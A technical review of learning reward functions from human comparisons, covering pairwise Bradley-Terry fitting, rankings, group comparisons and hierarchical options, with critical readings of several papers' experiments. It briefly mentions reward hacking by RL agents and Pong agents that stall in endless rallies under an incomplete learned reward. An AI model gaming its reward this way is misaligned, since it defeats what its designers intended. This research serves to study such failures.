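# Learning reward functions from human preferences over hierarchical or structured options

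## How comparisons become a reward function, and where structure can enter

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from an agent by asking them to compare examples of its behaviour. The person indicates which of two or more examples is better, rather than writing the goal down in numbers. A program fits a numerical score, the reward function, to the answers, and the agent trains to maximise it. In the most common version, every question concerns one pair, and the program treats each answer as independent of the rest. Other versions add structure by asking for rankings of several alternatives, allowing for alternatives that resemble one another, ordering the person's criteria by importance, or dividing the agent's task into parts and asking about those. These versions all modify the pairwise scheme, so it is hard to follow what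 each one changes without knowing how that scheme works.

### Rewards, policies and segments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves it to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$, and issues a reward $r(s,a)$, which is a single number. For a simulated walking robot the state might consist of joint angles and velocities, and the action of forces at the joints. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The return adds up the rewards over time and discounts the later ones:

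$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An agent can learn from experience how its environment behaves, but somebody has to supply the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers do this by hand for a standard walking task: they add terms for staying up and moving forward, and subtract a penalty for control effort. Poorly chosen terms or weights can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. The alternative is to learn the reward from people, and Yu and colleagues group the methods by what the person provides: demonstrations of the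 task, goal states to reach, or preferences. Preferences are the easiest to provide because the person only has to recognise better behaviour, not produce it. For example, someone who would struggle to make a one-legged robot do a backflip can still judge which of two attempts is better.

The judge usually compares segments. A segment is a short sequence of the agent's states and actions, $\sigma = ((s_0,a_0), \ldots, (s_{k-1},a_{k-1}))$, shown as a video clip.

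### Flat preference learning, step by step

Most later work builds on the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The agent starts with some policy, often a random one, and acts in the environment. The program cuts segments from the recorded behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who can prefer either segment, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The program discards the declined pairs and fits a neural network reward function $\hat r(s,a)$ to all the other comparisons so far. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then improves the policy, treating $\hat r$ as the true reward. Acting, comparing, reward fitting and policy training all run at the same time, so the person keeps comparing new segments as the policy improves.

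Fitting the reward requires an assumption about how rewards produce answers, and this is where the Bradley-Terry model comes in. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of $\hat r$ over the steps of a segment. The model gives the probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ as

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

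The log-odds of the preference, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference between the two rewards. A gap of 0 implies an even split, a gap of 1 implies that the person prefers the higher-reward segment 73% of the time, a gap of 2 implies 88%, and a gap of 3 implies 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

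The program chooses $\hat r$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ records the answer: all of its weight on the preferred segment, or half on each for a tie. Suppose the current reward puts $\sigma^1$ ahead by 1. If the person also picks $\sigma^1$, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss; if they pick $\sigma^2$, it adds 1.31, and the fit shifts to narrow or reverse the gap. A tie pulls the gap towards zero.

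The person judges a whole clip, but the reward attaches to single steps, so one answer doesn't show which moment earned the preference. The program can infer that only by fitting many clips that overlap in some respects and differ in others. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction about clips of equal length, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to zero mean and constant spread before training on it. Bradley-Terry implies that errors vanish as the reward gap between clips grows, but people can press the wrong key at any gap, so they treated one answer in ten as random. With that adjustment, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward clip a 71% chance of being preferred, rather than 73%, and no gap raises the chance above 95%.

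### What the 2017 experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent in each. The robotics tasks took 700 human comparisons and the Atari games 5,500. On the robotics tasks, the learned reward did nearly as well as the real one. The Atari results were more mixed. Agents improved substantially on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but with human labels the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task with no existing reward, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The comparisons covered under 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Before this, researchers had learned from human comparisons only in much simpler settings.

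In parallel runs, a program replaced the human labeller and always picked the segment with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. They were better on Ant, a four-legged walker, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as the program's or slightly worse. The evidence from human labels is limited, because each human curve shows a single run while the simulated curves average three or five, and the researchers supplied some of the labels themselves, including those for the backflip.

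A simulated labeller answers using one reward function, so its answers have exactly the form that flat preference learning assumes. Experiments with it can show how many comparisons a method needs when that assumption holds, but they cannot test whether it holds for people, whatever the sample size.

Two of the side experiments bear on how to compare methods fairly. In one, all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, using simulated labels, and the resulting reward captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless repeating rallies. The timing of questions therefore matters as well as their number. In the other experiment, longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, so the best clip length depends on which of the two is counted. People also needed a while to grasp what was happening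 in a clip, after which judging time grew roughly in line with its length. Structured questions raise the same difficulty, since ranking six clips counts as one query but takes far longer than comparing a single pair. A claim that a structured method needs "fewer queries" is hard to interpret without knowing how long each query takes to answer.

The basic method has changed little. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still starts from pairs of segments, the Bradley-Terry model and the cross-entropy loss, and the "user" who supplies the labels can be either a human or a proxy.

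### When no single score fits

Giving each alternative a single score is a strong assumption, because the log-odds of different comparisons must then be consistent with each other. Suppose people prefer A to B with log-odds of 1, and B to C with log-odds of 1. The score gap from A to C must then be 2, so people must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they choose A only 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. In general, scores must satisfy the cycle condition, which says that the log-odds around any loop of comparisons sum to zero, with the sign reversed wherever the loop runs from the less preferred alternative to the more preferred one. Here the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that if the comparisons connect all the alternatives, a set of scores fits the log-odds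 exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero, and the scores are then unique up to an added constant.

The majority in the example prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, which is a consistent ordering. But the strength of its preference for A over C does not equal the sum of the strengths for A over B and B over C.

A program can still fit Bradley-Terry to these preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the best fit in the example predicts 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C, where people chose 73% each time. This fit keeps the alternatives in the right order, but a fit can also get the order wrong. Xing constructs a case with true values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, in which people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is correct for every pair, but the fitted scores put B above A because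 B beats C by a wide margin, while A wins both of its comparisons narrowly. More answers to the same questions would not fix this, because the error comes from the fit rather than the sample. A different mix of questions would change the scores, so the reward partly reflects which pairs the researcher chose to show.

Xing tested how badly real comparisons violate the condition, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Loops that failed to cancel accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone, and a simulation test rejected every possible single score ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, though, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, part of which was noise. Counting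 ties as half-wins on the same pairs weakened the result to $p = 0.06$. The votes also pool many voters and prompts, and pooling can create cycles even if each voter follows a single score. On this evidence, a single score describes such data slightly inaccurately but is often usable. The test concerned whole language models, however, and it is unclear how far the results carry over to clips of a robot.

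### Options, subgoals and policies on two levels

The agent described so far picks one action at a time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning gives it longer units of behaviour, the best known of which is the option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines an option by three components: an initiation set, which lists the states where the option may start; its own policy; and a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. In the paper's example of a robot that grasps objects, the option can start when an object is nearby, its policy moves the arm and fingers, and it ends once the robot holds the object. "Option" here means a piece of behaviour, not one of a set of alternatives.

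An agent with options needs a policy at two levels. The higher-level policy selects an option based on the state. The lower-level policy then selects actions until the option terminates, and the higher-level policy selects another. A handful of higher-level decisions can cover hundreds of single steps.

A subgoal is an intermediate target that the higher-level policy sets for the lower-level one, such as a position for the robot's hand or a room to reach. In feudal reinforcement learning, the oldest version of this idea, a "manager" sets subgoals and a "worker" earns reward for reaching them. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) explains how the options and feudal frameworks differ in rewarding the lower level. In the options framework, the reward for choosing an option is the discounted sum of the ordinary rewards that arrive before it ends. In the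 feudal framework, the higher level receives the task reward, while the lower level has a separate reward that measures progress towards the current subgoal. A person might also judge this separate reward, or a program might learn it from comparisons.

Klissarov and colleagues point out that a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour altogether, and that dividing a task in a way that suits it poorly can slow learning. A well-matched division can speed learning up even without preferences. So when a hierarchical agent with a preference-based reward beats a flat agent, which has no options or subgoals, part of the gain may come from the hierarchy in the policy and not from the way people gave their judgements. Qian and colleagues dealt with this by training the same kind of two-level agent on hierarchical rewards and on flat rewards, which depend only on the current state and action,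 so that only the rewards differed.

### Where structure can enter

The pairwise scheme involves a design choice at each stage, and a method can add structure by changing any of these choices. The most visible one is the set of alternatives shown to the person. Ranking four segments gives six pairwise orderings in one answer, and the Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings. This changes how much information each question provides and how long it takes to answer, but the reward function itself can stay flat.

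When people choose among more than two alternatives, similarity between the alternatives matters. If two clips in a set of three show nearly the same behaviour, people who like that behaviour will split their choices between them, and a model that scores each clip separately can score both too low. Methods that group alternatives into families try to correct for this without changing the agent or its task.

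Structure can also enter through the criteria behind a comparison. A person may care about several measurable things, such as queue length and waiting time at a traffic light, but some far more than others. A flat method leaves these criteria implicit in the person's answers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) have an expert rank the feedback signals by importance. A program then compares the segments on each signal in that order and produces the labels.

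Structure in the agent's task changes what the person judges. In the standard scheme, the program cuts segments at arbitrary points, so a clip may begin halfway through one subtask and end halfway through the next. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that options divide behaviour at natural points, and cites 2018 work by Pinsler and colleagues that asked for preferences over the outcomes of options. The structure can also go into the reward. Qian and colleagues let the higher-level reward depend on the previous option, so it can reward an agent for switching to a different kind of item after each delivery. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot do this unless the state records the last delivery.

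Finally, methods can put structure into the model of the judge, by describing what the person foresees when planning ahead or, as in Xing's account of limited attention, what they fail to notice. The Bradley-Terry formula adds up only the reward inside the clip, but someone who watches a robot walk briskly towards a door may approve because they expect it to go through, although nothing worth rewarding has happened yet. The formula also applies no discount, which implies that the judge is indifferent to when things happen within the clip, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged.

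Researchers use "hierarchical" for several of these, and paper titles are a poor guide to which one they mean. Bukharin and colleagues use it for the order of importance among feedback signals, and they end up with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward on states and actions. Qian and colleagues mean two levels in the agent and in its reward, and note that others use the term for the relative importance of several flat rewards. In *SPLASH!* (2025), the word describes demonstrations built from options, but the learning step still compares pairs of whole trajectories. These uses rest on unrelated assumptions. Someone may rank their criteria strictly but have no view on how a robot should divide up its work, so success with ranked criteria at a traffic light is no evidence that asking about subgoals would help a robot arm.

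## Rankings and groups instead of single pairs

The smallest change to the pairwise scheme is to show more than two clips at a time. The person can then rank them all, pick the best one, or say which of two sets is better. The reward function stays flat, and only the question and the formula that links rewards to answers change.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the clips and sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and carries on until one is left. If $\sigma^{(1)}$ is the clip in first place and $\sigma^{(K)}$ the clip in last place, the probability of the whole ranking is

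$$\hat P(\sigma^{(1)} \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^{(K)}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\hat R(\sigma^{(j)})}}$$

Each factor is the chance of one choice. The last factor is always 1, because only one clip remains, so with two clips the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose clips A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The person picks A first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) \approx 0.67$, then picks B over C with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0) \approx 0.73$, which leaves C last. The correct order therefore has a probability of about $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$. The most likely mistake is to swap A and B (0.22), then to swap B and C (0.18), while the reverse order has a probability of 0.02. To fit the reward, the program again minimises the negative logarithm of the probability. The correct ranking adds 0.72 to the loss and the reverse adds 3.72.

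The model keeps Bradley-Terry's strong assumption that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever else is in the set. This fails when some clips resemble one another. The model also assumes that people take as much care over the bottom places as over the top one. If someone thinks hard about the winner and then orders the rest at random, everything below first place is noise, but the model treats the whole ranking as equally reliable.

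### What an answer can tell, and what it costs

A question with $n$ possible answers yields at most $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the information from a yes-or-no question with even odds. The limits below assume no ties or refusals.

| Question | Clips shown | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Best of four | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
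| Best of five | 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| Full ranking of three | 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| Full ranking of five | 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 1.38 |
| Better of two groups of four | 8 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.13 |

An answer provides the maximum information only if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand. Even then, some of that information may be about noise in the judge's choices and not about the reward. If two clips are equally good, the judge chooses between them at random. The choice is unpredictable, so it counts as a full bit, but it is almost no help in working out which clip deserves the higher reward.

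Picking the best of four clips gives twice as much information per question as comparing a pair, but no more per clip watched. Only a full ranking gives more on both measures. Sorting four clips by two-way comparisons takes at least five comparisons in the worst case, so a person who ranks them this way makes about as many judgements as someone who answers five separate pairs. The ranking saves viewing time, because it shows four clips while five separate pairs show ten. Ranking is therefore much more worthwhile when most of the time goes to watching than when it goes to deciding.

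Researchers who want to compare two methods using equal resources have to choose whether to equalize the number of questions, clips, judgements or resulting training pairs, or the minutes of a person's time. Computing time can also be the scarce resource. The system in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several users complained about the wait. When generating questions is this slow, a question that takes longer to answer may still save time overall.

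### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent evidence

Many programs break each ranking into all the pairs it implies and fit those pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead of using the Plackett-Luce formula. A ranking of ten items gives 45 pairs.

The loss treats these pairs as independent answers, although they come from one ranking. Once a person has put A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, so the third pair adds no new judgement. Three independent answers could form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Bradley-Terry gives the two possible cycles a combined probability of 13%, although no ranking can contain one. Counting pairs also overstates how much information the person has given. A ranking of ten items produces 45 pairs, which could hold up to 45 bits if they were independent, but the ranking holds at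 most 21.8.

Mistakes multiply in the same way. If someone ranks four clips and accidentally puts the best one last, three of the six derived pairs are wrong. A program that assumes the pairs are independent counts this as three separate pieces of evidence against that clip. It will also underestimate the uncertainty in its fit, which matters if it uses that uncertainty to choose the next question.

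Pairs derived from rankings are still useful. Under Plackett-Luce, each pair taken alone has exactly its Bradley-Terry probability, so with enough rankings the fit approaches the right rewards. But fitting to these pairs uses the data less efficiently and makes the estimates seem more certain than they are. Experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are in practice.

### Full rankings against picking the best

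Palan and colleagues compared asking someone to pick the best clip from a set with asking them to rank the same set. Their reward function was a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. The program kept a probability distribution over the weights and chose clips so that any answer would rule out as much of it as possible. It used the Plackett-Luce formula to learn from the full rankings.

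They tested both methods in a driving simulator and a simulated moon landing, with three or five clips per question, 25 questions per run and eight runs per condition. A program answered the questions using known weights. Full rankings brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones than picking the best clip did, in both environments and at both set sizes. Ranking three clips did as well as picking the best of five. The limits above for these two questions are similar, at 2.6 and 2.3 bits, which suggests that in this setting the benefit of rankings was roughly what the bit counts would predict.

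The two versions used equal numbers of questions and clips, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It doesn't account for the effort of ranking, because a simulated labeller orders five clips as easily as it picks one. The same researchers also had 15 people train a physical robot arm, but those participants gave one demonstration and then chose between pairs, so the evidence for the advantage of rankings in this work comes only from simulated answers.

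### A ranked list built from two-way comparisons

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which builds a ranking from pairwise comparisons, so a person doesn't have to rank a whole list at once. The person answers "better", "worse" or "equal", as in flat preference learning, and only the choice of pairs differs.

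LiRE starts a ranked list with one clip and inserts others one at a time. The person first compares each new clip with one from the middle of the list. If they prefer the new clip, they next compare it with one from the middle of the upper half. If they prefer the old clip, they next compare the new one with a clip from the middle of the lower half. If they call the two equal, the new clip joins that level. Placing a clip in a list with 15 levels takes at most four answers. LiRE then derives every pair that the finished list implies.

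LiRE uses its answers on fewer clips and learns more about each. In the main experiments, each answer yielded an average of 11.3 training pairs and 0.47 new clips, whereas an answer about an independent pair yields one training pair and two new clips. With 500 answers, LiRE thus ranked about 240 clips and derived more than 5,000 pairs, while the flat learner saw 1,000 clips and had 500 pairs. Because both methods used the same number of two-way answers, this is a cleaner test than one that counts a whole ranking and a single pair as one query each.

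Choi and colleagues worked offline, where the agent learns only from recorded behaviour and cannot try anything new. They first had to build suitable data, because offline algorithms can do well on the standard benchmark even when the reward is wrong. In their own data, performance drops when the reward is wrong. For example, on a task of closing a box with a robot arm, the agent succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and less than 1% with a reward of zero everywhere. A simulated labeller supplied the preferences by comparing the clips' true rewards, and called two clips equal when the difference was small.

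LiRE also makes a second change, unrelated to ranking. Bradley-Terry gives each clip a weight of $e^{\hat R}$, but LiRE uses $\hat R$ itself and keeps it positive, so the probability of preferring the first clip becomes $\hat R(\sigma^1)/(\hat R(\sigma^1)+\hat R(\sigma^2))$. This linear score stretches the differences among good clips. Choi and colleagues tested both scores with independent pairs and with ranked lists on eight robot-arm tasks, using 500 answers and six random seeds. Averaged over the tasks, the exponential score gave a 40% success rate with independent pairs and 46% with ranked lists, while the linear score gave 54% and 75%. The full method therefore gained about 34 points over independent pairs with the exponential score, but switching from pairs to lists added only 5 points under the exponential score and 21 under the linear one.

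Training time mattered too. With 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, the exponential score gave 57% with independent pairs and 75% with lists. The independent-pairs baseline had evidently been undertrained, but the benefit of the list also grew with longer training. The paper's most striking claim is that LiRE with 200 answers beat independent pairs with 1,000, but LiRE used the linear score in that comparison and the pairs used the exponential one, so it doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the score.

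Other results suggest that the list itself helps. Choi and colleagues kept the total at 500 answers and varied how many went into each list before a new one began. On a lever-pulling task, the success rate was 70% with independent pairs, 93% with 20 answers per list and 99% with a single list. Longer lists also did better on a button-pressing task, though less steadily.

#### Pairwise loss and listwise loss

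The program could also fit the whole ranked list at once, using a listwise loss. Choi and colleagues tried this, and the pairs derived from the list usually did better. With 1,000 answers, derived pairs did better on six of the eight tasks and averaged 83%, against 70% for the listwise loss. With 500, they did better on five and averaged 75% against 67%, but nearly all of that gap came from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where derived pairs reached 79% and the listwise loss 18%. Both averaged 74% on the other seven tasks.

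The listwise loss also differed from the Plackett-Luce formula given above. Choi and colleagues wanted to match an entire distribution over orderings, but that takes a lot of computation because ten clips have more than three million orderings. They instead matched each clip's chance of coming first among the ten. This required target scores, which they spaced evenly by rank, even though a ranking doesn't show whether the step from first to second is as large as the step from ninth to tenth. The derived pairs needed no target scores, which may explain their advantage. The Plackett-Luce probability of one observed ranking doesn't need them either, and it has only one factor per clip, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well that formula would have done.

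#### Noise, people and transitivity

All the derived pairs depend on transitivity. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, LiRE assumes without asking that they prefer A to C. A wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong half of the list, and later questions cannot move it back. The method still held up when Choi and colleagues flipped answers at random. On the lever task, using the linear score for both, LiRE with 30% of answers flipped did better than independent pairs with none flipped. But random flips are less harmful than consistent cycles in a person's preferences, because random flips tend to cancel out across many clips and cycles do not.

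There is little evidence from human labellers. One of the researchers gave 200 answers under each method for a single button-pressing task. With the exponential score, success rose from 38% for independent pairs to 78% for the ranked list, and with the linear score from 43% to 91%. The differences are large, but they come from one labeller who had helped to design the method.

### Rankings supplied by a vision-language model

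In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, because a program doesn't tire of ranking as a person does. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a description of a task and several still images of a simulated robot arm, and asked it to order the images by progress. They then fitted a reward to rankings of three, four or five images, using either the full Plackett-Luce formula or pairs derived from each ranking.

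Katkuri and colleagues report that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved in 2023 that the full formula uses ranking data more efficiently than derived pairs do in the long run. They also report that Lee, Yi and Oh found derived pairs faster to compute and better in experiments. Katkuri and colleagues' own design allows a direct test, because both versions used the same kind of ranking and the same number of queries. Each run had 182 rounds of four queries. The figures below are average success rates over five seeds.

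| Labels and fitting method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of three, derived pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, derived pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, derived pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
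| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No ranking size was best on every task, and results varied so much between seeds that most of these gaps could be due to chance. The standard error for single pairs on Door Close was about 20 points. Of nine tests comparing Plackett-Luce with derived pairs, only one was significant at the usual threshold (rankings of five on Button Press, $p = 0.045$), and its p-value rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of tests. Katkuri and colleagues stress that on every task at least one ranking size matched or came close to the pairwise methods, but this compares the best of three sizes, chosen after the results were known, with only one result for single pairs.

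The runs again had equal numbers of queries but unequal amounts of input. The 728 queries in each run covered 1,456 images when the model compared pairs and 3,640 when it ranked five. By the limits given earlier, the rankings of five could have held almost seven times as much information as the pairs, yet they produced no consistent gain. This may be because the model cannot reliably order five similar images, so the additional places in the ranking are mostly noise. The researchers raise this risk but did not measure how often the rankings were right.

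They also cut the number of queries to see whether one ranking could replace several pairs. With a single ranking of three per round on Drawer Open, Plackett-Luce succeeded 49% of the time and derived pairs 55%, against 89% for four single pairs per round. The Plackett-Luce runs ranged from 0% to 85%. The shortfall was not statistically significant ($p = 0.093$), but with five seeds this is weak evidence against a real difference. The rankings also used fewer queries and images (182 and 546) than the single pairs (728 and 1,456).

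### One judgement about two groups

Asking which of two groups is better may be easier to answer than asking about a single pair, and the answer may be right more often, though eight clips then yield only one yes-or-no answer. If the clips in one group beat their counterparts by a reward gap of 1, a person judging a single pair picks the better clip 73% of the time, while a majority over five such pairs is right 88% of the time. Random differences between individual clips cancel out, so the person sees what the clips in each group have in common.

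Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) used group comparisons in *Promptable Behaviors* to adapt a household robot to its user. They trained one policy in advance to handle any mixture of five objectives, including speed, safety and thorough exploration, so learning someone's preferences only required finding five weights. The runs within each group come from similar weights, which differ between the two groups. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the program finds the best-fitting weights among those that remain.

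The design lets researchers hold the number of runs equal. Fifty pairs, 25 comparisons between groups of two, and 10 comparisons between groups of five each show a person 100 runs. Hwang and colleagues measured how closely the resulting weights matched those chosen by experts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The pairs scored 0.36, the groups of two 0.94, and the groups of five 0.86. Pairs needed 500 comparisons to reach 0.90. In a separate evaluation, people saw a scenario, such as finding an object without waking a child, and chose between a run trained for it and a run trained for another scenario, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They picked the intended run 55% of the time when the weights came from pairs, 65% with groups of two, and 59% with groups of five. The paper reports a 17.8% gain, which is the relative increase from 55% to 65%.

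The answers came from people, who gave fewer of them in the group conditions, so the result is more persuasive than a simulation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because the fitting method also changed. The pairwise version maximised the Bradley-Terry likelihood and had no rule for excluding regions. An index of how unevenly the weights were spread was exactly 0.8 for pairs, whether there were 20, 50 or 500 of them. An ordinary Gini index equals 0.8 when one of five weights has the entire total. If this index works the same way, the pairwise fit put all its weight on a single objective, and with few answers it often chose the wrong one. A different way of fitting the same 50 pairs might have narrowed the gap.

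### Letting people choose the groups

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the user decide what to compare. Their interface shows all the clips of behaviour sampled in the current round in a tree, grouped by similarity. To build the tree, the program stretches or compresses clips in time before measuring how different they are, so that the same movement at two speeds counts as similar. It then merges the closest clips into small clusters and those into larger ones. "Hierarchical" here refers to this tree, as the agent has no options or subgoals and the reward is the usual flat one.

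The tree appears as a circular chart, with single clips on the inside and larger clusters further out. Clicking on a cluster selects the whole branch below it. The user picks two branches, watches the clips side by side and says which group is closer to the goal. They can first remove clips that don't belong or move them to the other group. Lines across the chart show past comparisons and suggested new ones. The program suggests pairs of groups for which the predictions of three separately trained reward networks differ on the difference between the groups but agree on the clips within each, and it favours groups of similar size.

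A branch is only useful if its clips have similar rewards. Kompatscher and colleagues tested this on ten sets of behaviour with known rewards. Rewards varied less within the tree's clusters than within clusters from two common methods for plotting such data in two dimensions, and both differences were significant ($p = 0.0001$ and $p = 0.0016$).

#### From a group judgement to training pairs

A group of $m$ clips and a group of $n$ clips can form $m \times n$ pairs. An earlier system by Zhang and colleagues used all of them. Kompatscher and colleagues tried that and found that policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour, so they sample only $\max(m,n)$ pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. For groups of eight and five clips, that means eight pairs instead of 40.

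Dependence between pairs is a worse problem here than with rankings. All 40 pairs would come from one judgement worth a single bit, unless the user had also rearranged the groups. Some would also be false, because a group can be better overall and still contain clips that are worse than some in the other group. A ranking places every clip, so its derived pairs follow from what the person said, whereas pairs derived from groups are guesses. Sampling fewer pairs keeps one broad judgement from outweighing many others, but it doesn't make the remaining pairs independent.

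#### The simulations

Kompatscher and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, including a hopping robot, a two-legged walker and a car climbing a hill, with five runs per condition. They compared three simulated users. The first judged single pairs that the program picked where its reward networks' predictions differed most. The second judged groups of at most eight clips that the program picked. The third picked its own groups, standing in for a person exploring the chart. The second and third users preferred the group with the higher average reward plus noise, and skipped groups that overlapped too much.

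When the user picked its own groups, the resulting policies scored 69% higher than those from single pairs ($p = 0.009$). Their average final reward was higher on all six tasks, though on some tasks it varied enormously between runs. When the program picked the groups, the policies scored 41% higher than those from pairs, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.107$). These percentages should be read cautiously, because the researchers rescaled the rewards before combining the tasks, and a percentage gain depends on where the rescaled zero lies.

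The larger difficulty is that the three rewards were learned from very different amounts of data. The pairwise user supplied 400 preferences on average, the self-directed group user 690, and the user with program-picked groups 1,209, all counted as training pairs after sampling.

Kompatscher and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with equal numbers of preferences. On the rescaled measure, self-directed groups averaged 0.92, single pairs 0.58, and program-picked groups about 0. Program-picked groups were significantly worse than both single pairs ($p = 0.035$) and self-directed groups ($p < 0.001$). The difference between self-directed groups and single pairs was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.078$).

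Which experiment is fairer depends on which resource is limited. Kompatscher and colleagues call the second unrealistic, since the purpose of groups is to get more preferences from each judgement. They have a point, because with up to eight preferences per judgement, a group user could reach 400 with as few as 50 judgements. But watching 16 clips takes longer than watching two, so 50 group judgements still take substantial time, and neither simulation accounts for the user's time. The second does show that preferences from program-picked groups are individually less useful than independent ones, as one would expect if several of them repeat the same judgement.

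The self-directed user had another advantage, because it chose its groups by their true average returns and spread its comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. Kompatscher and colleagues reason that a person could see these differences by exploring, but a person has to watch clips to find them and will sometimes be wrong, whereas the simulated user looked them up. No pairwise user had this information, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from judging groups or from knowing which behaviour to compare. Program-picked groups did worse than pairs with the same number of preferences, which suggests that the choice of comparisons accounted for most of the gain.

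#### Ten experts, equal time

In the user study, ten participants with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning trained the hopping robot with both interfaces, and half started with each one. They had the same amount of time to give feedback with each interface, seven rounds of three minutes, and the reward and policy were retrained between rounds. Participants were told to judge mainly by movement to the right and to settle near ties by the height of the robot's centre. With the group interface, they were also told to follow the program's suggestions about two-thirds of the time.

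In equal time, the participants produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and nine of the ten produced more with groups. This figure again counts training pairs, several of which can come from one decision, so it doesn't mean that people decided faster. Measured against the true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs, even though sampling training pairs from the groups can itself introduce errors.

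The policies trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 with pairs, and were better for seven of the ten participants. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant, because the sample was small. This is still the most relevant comparison of the two interfaces, because it counts everything the user did with each, including the time spent looking for groups. It covers one easy-to-judge task, and the participants were specialists who had half an hour of training on the tools beforehand.

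The researchers also used the group interface themselves to teach movements that have no existing reward function. They taught the hopping robot to do a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, but did not try the same movement with pairs for comparison.

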